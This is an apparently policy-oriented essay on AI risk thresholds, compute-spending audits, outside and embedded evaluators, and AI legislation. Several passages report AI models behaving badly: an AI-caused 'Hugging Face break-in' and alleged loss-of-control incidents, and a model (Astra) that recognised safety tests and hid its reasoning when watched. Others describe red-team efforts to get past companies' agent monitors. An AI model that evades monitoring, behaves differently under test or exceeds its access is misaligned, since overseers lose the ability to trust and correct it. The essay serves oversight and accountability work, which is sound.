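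The unit used to measure risk also matters. Suppose a regulator adapted the aircraft target to allow one catastrophic failure per billion decisions by AI agents. Anthropic's main internal platform handled more than a billion decisions in August 2026. At that volume, it could cause about one catastrophe a month and still meet the target.

People also disagree about how much they stand to gain from AI. Someone who expects it to save a million lives a year, and who cares only about the expected number of lives, could accept up to a 1 in 8,000 chance each year that AI kills everyone alive. Someone who expects it to save 10,000 lives a year could accept only 1 in 800,000. Anyone who also counted future generations would accept less. Shipping regulators avoided some of this argument by calculating aviation's benefit per death, with benefit measured by company revenue, and applying that ratio to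 ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's possible benefits, such as scientific discoveries.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, instead try a threshold from California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of harm a year worldwide, and calculate how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview might add. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be with unrestricted public access. This implies that unrestricted access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year.

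They present most of the inputs as their own illustrative judgements, and they acknowledge that the law refers to damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. Checking the result would be even harder, because the estimate for cybercrime has a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and an extra $1 billion would be too small to detect. The figure could help a developer set targets for its safeguards, but a regulator couldn't use crime statistics to tell whether the developer had met them.

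### When no number is defensible

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. Koessler and colleagues still recommend that developers write down a limit on risk and use it to help decide which capabilities require stronger safeguards. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates, so they would not have developers rely on the limit alone until the estimates improve.

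Regulators could also adopt a provisional standard with an expiry date. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for cyberattacks that doesn't depend on their dollar estimates, so a regulator could adopt it before settling what a cyberattack costs. Developers would have to strengthen their safeguards once a model could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, using a fixed amount of computing. No model had done this before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A regulator that had adopted this standard would have needed a harder test within months to distinguish between newer models.

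An expiry date forces this kind of review. Without one, even a tentative number can last for decades. HSE first suggested its limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers more than 30 years ago, in a document about nuclear power stations, and said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles of its framework. But if the rule lapses on the expiry date, companies will gain by delaying its replacement. A law could instead make the standard stricter by default, for example by reducing the permitted increase in risk from 20% to 10% unless the regulator publishes reasons for keeping it at 20%. Developers could fairly object that this would make it hard to plan training runs that cost billions of dollars.

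A regulator could also assume the worst credible case. British regulators did something similar for workplace chemicals when they had too little data to calculate the probability of disease. HSE describes taking the highest exposure at which researchers had observed no harm and dividing it by an uncertainty factor. If workers showed no harm at 50 units, a factor of 10 would give a limit of 5. For biological risk, a regulator could assume that AI makes novices 2.62 times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks, the top of the trial's range, until a larger trial produces a lower figure. A developer that believed its model was safer would then have a reason to pay for the larger trial.

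This works only if the range has a sensible upper end. Public guesses of the chance of an AI catastrophe go above 95%, and a regulator that used the highest would have to ban every frontier model. If it excluded the extreme guesses, it would again be choosing a number by judgement, though it would at least have to explain which ones it had rejected.

A regulator could also require developers to pay for measurement before releasing a model widely. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological risk, they found too little evidence to support any threshold, but they identified which measurements were missing. Even if a larger laboratory trial cost $50 million, that would be only 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The requirement would make the company that profits from the model bear the burden of uncertainty, instead of the people exposed to it. Its main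 weakness is that a trial can take months, and newer models may replace the ones it tested. Some harms, such as emotional dependence, may appear only after many people have used a model. For those, a regulator could allow a small release first and require the developer to study its users before expanding it.

None of these methods determines who should choose the tolerable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) also calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and reports that no major jurisdiction had yet set them. The strongest objection is that a government may be no more neutral than a company. A government that wants to win a race with another country may tolerate a great deal of risk,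 and one that dislikes a particular developer may set a limit that only that developer fails to meet.

Britain's experience suggests a way to make the decision more open. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, so that the public, experts and Parliament could express an opinion. He wrote, in a passage HSE later quoted, that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE based its limit for accidents with 50 deaths on a decision about industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament had discussed the danger from the plants, and ministers had judged that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable.

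Legislators could do the same for AI by taking a model already in use, examining a published estimate of its risk and deciding whether they would accept that risk. This would be easier than choosing a probability in the abstract, and it would give developers and their critics a precedent to argue from. But people around Canvey Island could vote for the Parliament that discussed their risk, whereas most people exposed to a frontier model live outside the country that regulates its developer.

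## Who checks the figures and the claims

A limit on risk or a minimum share of spending on safety does little good if only the developer can tell whether it has complied. An outside auditor can check a developer's reported safety spending, its safety process, or its claim that a model is safe enough. Suppose a company reports that 6% of its R&D compute goes to safety, that it tests every model for biological risk before release, and that its newest model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An auditor could use the company's records and test logs to confirm the 6% and that the tests were run. The newest model could still be dangerous, because the spending may have achieved little or the tests may have been too easy.

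### A ledger for compute

Spending should be the easiest of these to audit. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) says that outsiders can verify, now or in the near future, how much compute a developer has and how it divides that compute between training and running models. It is harder for them to tell safety research from capability research, because both run on the same chips and can look alike. Anthropic's disclosed safety share of 6% depends on how the company itself classified its projects.

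In November 2026, Dean and Larsen set out a four-step scheme for checking such figures. The developer first logs every job that runs on its chips, measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Each entry gives the type of chip, the time, and details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and training | Who ran the job, its code and data, and any AI agents that started it or that it started |
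| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the exchange feeds into training |
| Using models inside the company | The account, the model, the amount of text, and any research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | Who ran the monitor, the model, and the job it was watching |

The company then converts the hours into a common unit, because new chips do much more per hour than old ones. Suppose safety researchers use 600 hours on old chips, while capability researchers use 400 hours on chips that are 2.5 times as powerful. Safety gets 60% of the hours but only 37.5% of the compute. People and AI models work together to classify the jobs, counting all mixed-purpose work as capability research. The company also estimates how much compute is idle, including spare chips and new racks that nobody has switched on.

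In the third step, the company would publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much compute went to customers, misuse filters, capability research and other research, and how much sat idle. It would also publish its conversion ratios, any discrepancies its auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error. Finally, a third party would verify the whole disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements are punished. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move the figures as soon as possible to financial filings or to disclosures under a regulation with real penalties. A chief executive who could be liable for a wrong number has good reason to have it checked first. Anthropic already makes financial filings that could include the figures, since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

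The basic version of the scheme would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a lot to gain from misreporting. Definitions and computing power outside the company both leave some room for misreporting. Staff may also stretch a category without anyone deciding to lie. Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat.

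If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, an audit could easily distinguish a developer that uses 66% for capability research from one that uses 20%. But if a developer reported a safety share of 6%, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 12%, so nobody could enforce a 5% minimum. A 25% minimum would be much easier to check. The 6% error is an estimate for a new proposal, not a result from a completed audit.

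The same log could help an auditor check Anthropic's promised 14-day wait, because it links each model to the research jobs the model launched. Someone would still have to decide which of those jobs were capability research.

### Grades from public documents

Outsiders who cannot see a company's records can still grade what it publishes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

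The reviewers relied mainly on public policies, research and company disclosures. The institute also sent a survey to all nine companies, and five completed it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and every company that failed was among these four. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions, but a careful company that kept quiet would probably lose marks too, so the grades reflect openness as well as safety.

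The institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and the panel that graded the companies included researchers who share that concern, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. A panel with different views might well have given different grades, especially for existential safety, where the whole industry did worst. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify, because their customers add safety controls of their own.

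This matters less for findings that anyone can check. The reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. A sceptic can compare the old and new policies without trusting the panel. The index is useful for tracking such changes and for pressing companies to answer questions. It can't confirm how much a company spends on safety, or whether its staff follow its policies when nobody is watching.

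METR staff have examined some of those internal practices directly. In March 2026, one employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, a METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR (2026) reports that both exercises found new weaknesses. Both companies could truthfully have said in a policy document that they monitored their agents, and a reviewer reading only public documents would not have found the weaknesses.

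### METR's review of a risk report

Auditing a safety claim takes more judgement. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that conclusion but finds that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

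Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement, which included an internal review, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR could also use material from an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions.

Because Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomy, the claim rested mainly on the survey, which 16 employees answered. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write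 any percentage.

Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. After the follow-up, fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, and one had not given a usable answer. METR also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, which could bias the results in one direction. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

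The argument had a wider gap, because Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. Even if people still chose the direction, AI that ran all the experiments could speed up progress enormously and so create much the same danger.

METR rated several of these problems as significant but none as critical, because it had other evidence. Its own tests had found limits to what the model could do, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. A company has no evidence from public use when it has just finished training a model, which is when a decision about safety matters most.

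The review took nine weeks from the first shared document to publication. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information but made no redactions. It could also have vetoed publication. METR was free to say publicly throughout that it was doing the review, which reduced the danger of a veto because people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR still wants companies to be able to make only redactions in future, with no veto.

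### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model from outside misses any harm it did during training or internal use, and any weaknesses in the controls around it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

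Anthropic's chief executive promised this in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match him. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

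OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

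Its terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic, judging by UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Roughly what the company's own risk teams can see | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Staff share information as with a colleague | Only staff whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest names |
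| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything too difficult or risky to share, or that would expose intellectual property |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrowly defined categories of information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

Neither company may suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable, and both evaluators can tell the public when redactions are a problem. But according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. He welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

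By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect such actions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). This is a disappointing start, although the public knows about the limits only because Apollo had secured the right to explain them.

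Anthropic's other evaluators also have less access than METR. The company is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Because outside evaluators can work under very different arrangements, a reader needs to know which one applied to a given report.

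A proposed scale of four AI assurance levels would make such differences easier to see. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's spring review probably belongs near the bottom, since it depended heavily on documents that Anthropic supplied. Embedded evaluators should reach a higher level because they can look for evidence themselves, but six people who rely on a company's own systems could still miss deliberate deception.

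### What the law requires

No US federal law requires these audits. At the end of September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (xAI's new name) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes their promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that the accord is voluntary and gives no clear instructions for the reviews. OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, so a company can apparently meet the pledge on terms it negotiated itself.

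States have gone somewhat further. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but developers have more than a year before then and could release several generations of models in that time. California's SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor. As introduced in 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, would let developers seek voluntary certification from private bodies approved by the state. Certified companies would gain some protection if someone sued them over harm, which would give them equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. Californian legislators have also proposed a public registry of AI auditors, which would make it easier to check an auditor's background but would not require developers to hire one.

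Federal legislation could strengthen these rules or remove them. Amodei wants a law that requires testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Yet Tech Trenches points out that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress would have overridden state rules on third-party evaluation. Two days after the full draft became public, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change that part. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would turn much of the Californian approach into federal law and permanently override the states. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, nobody else could enforce it if the responsible federal official chose not to.

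The elections of November 2026 made a strong law only slightly more likely. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. He thinks narrower measures, including protection for AI employees who report wrongdoing, might attract enough votes from both parties. Such protection would help auditors a great deal, because engineers know whether a "safety" project is really product research.

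Courts can also obtain evidence without a developer's consent. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI may dispute how the state counted them, but if the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do.

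### Who chooses the auditor?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator who expects to need a company's permission again next year has a reason to soften their criticism, even if the company doesn't pay them.

METR is in a better position than most. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can probably survive without any one company's goodwill. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that in METR's early years, developers gave it compute credits and informal access, but it had no formal arrangements for evaluating their models. Formal terms are a clear improvement, but however much money METR has, it can't evaluate a model that a developer refuses to show it.

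Anthropic says its evaluators must own no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. It compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, who work for an agency with legal powers.

Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are chosen matters a lot. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Economists ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors instead. These auditors were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Random checks on auditors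 might achieve less for AI, because judging a model is much harder than measuring smoke. But a government could copy the central fund and the random assignment without first solving any scientific problem.

The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified auditors. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could help it compare the two. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make a small group of experts even harder to share.

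A company could also let someone other than its managers request a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request an outside review of the risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Trust had not done so as of August 2026.

### Secrets that are also evidence

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information from the public, and evaluators who hold it can become targets for attackers. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

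Trade secrets are often the best evidence about risk, as with METR's report on how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating, so a company that controls redactions can weaken a finding without disputing it. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced much freer terms for METR.

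Edits to a report can matter even when its conclusions stay the same. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face break-in and removed non-public information before publication, according to RBC-Ukraine. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed. More than 200 scientists and researchers have since signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors against retaliation.

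Readers can judge a redacted report better if the evaluator lists what it asked for, what the company refused, and whether the missing material would change the conclusion. METR has proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. These rules would not expose training secrets. For the most sensitive evidence, a second evaluator could read the full report and confirm that the public version is a fair summary.

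### What counts as passing?

Financial auditors apply standards that the company did not write, but AI evaluators have no comparable standards for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that testing gets less accurate as researchers move from single models to systems of many agents.

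The lack of criteria matters less for a spending account, because the auditor only has to compare the published shares with the log under an agreed definition. An auditor checking process can compare a company's conduct with its framework, though the company wrote the framework and can change it. Two competent auditors checking a safety claim could see the same evidence and disagree about whether it is good enough.

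In its spring review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the evidence for it was inadequate. Anthropic passed if the auditor only has to believe the model is safe, but not if the developer has to prove it. A regulator would have to choose between these standards before the audit, because the company would prefer whichever one it had met.

It would also have to decide what happens when the auditor can't tell whether a model is safe. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised around half of its safety tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, she reports, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that put the burden of proof on the developer would have delayed the release until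 OpenAI found better evidence or restricted what the model could do.
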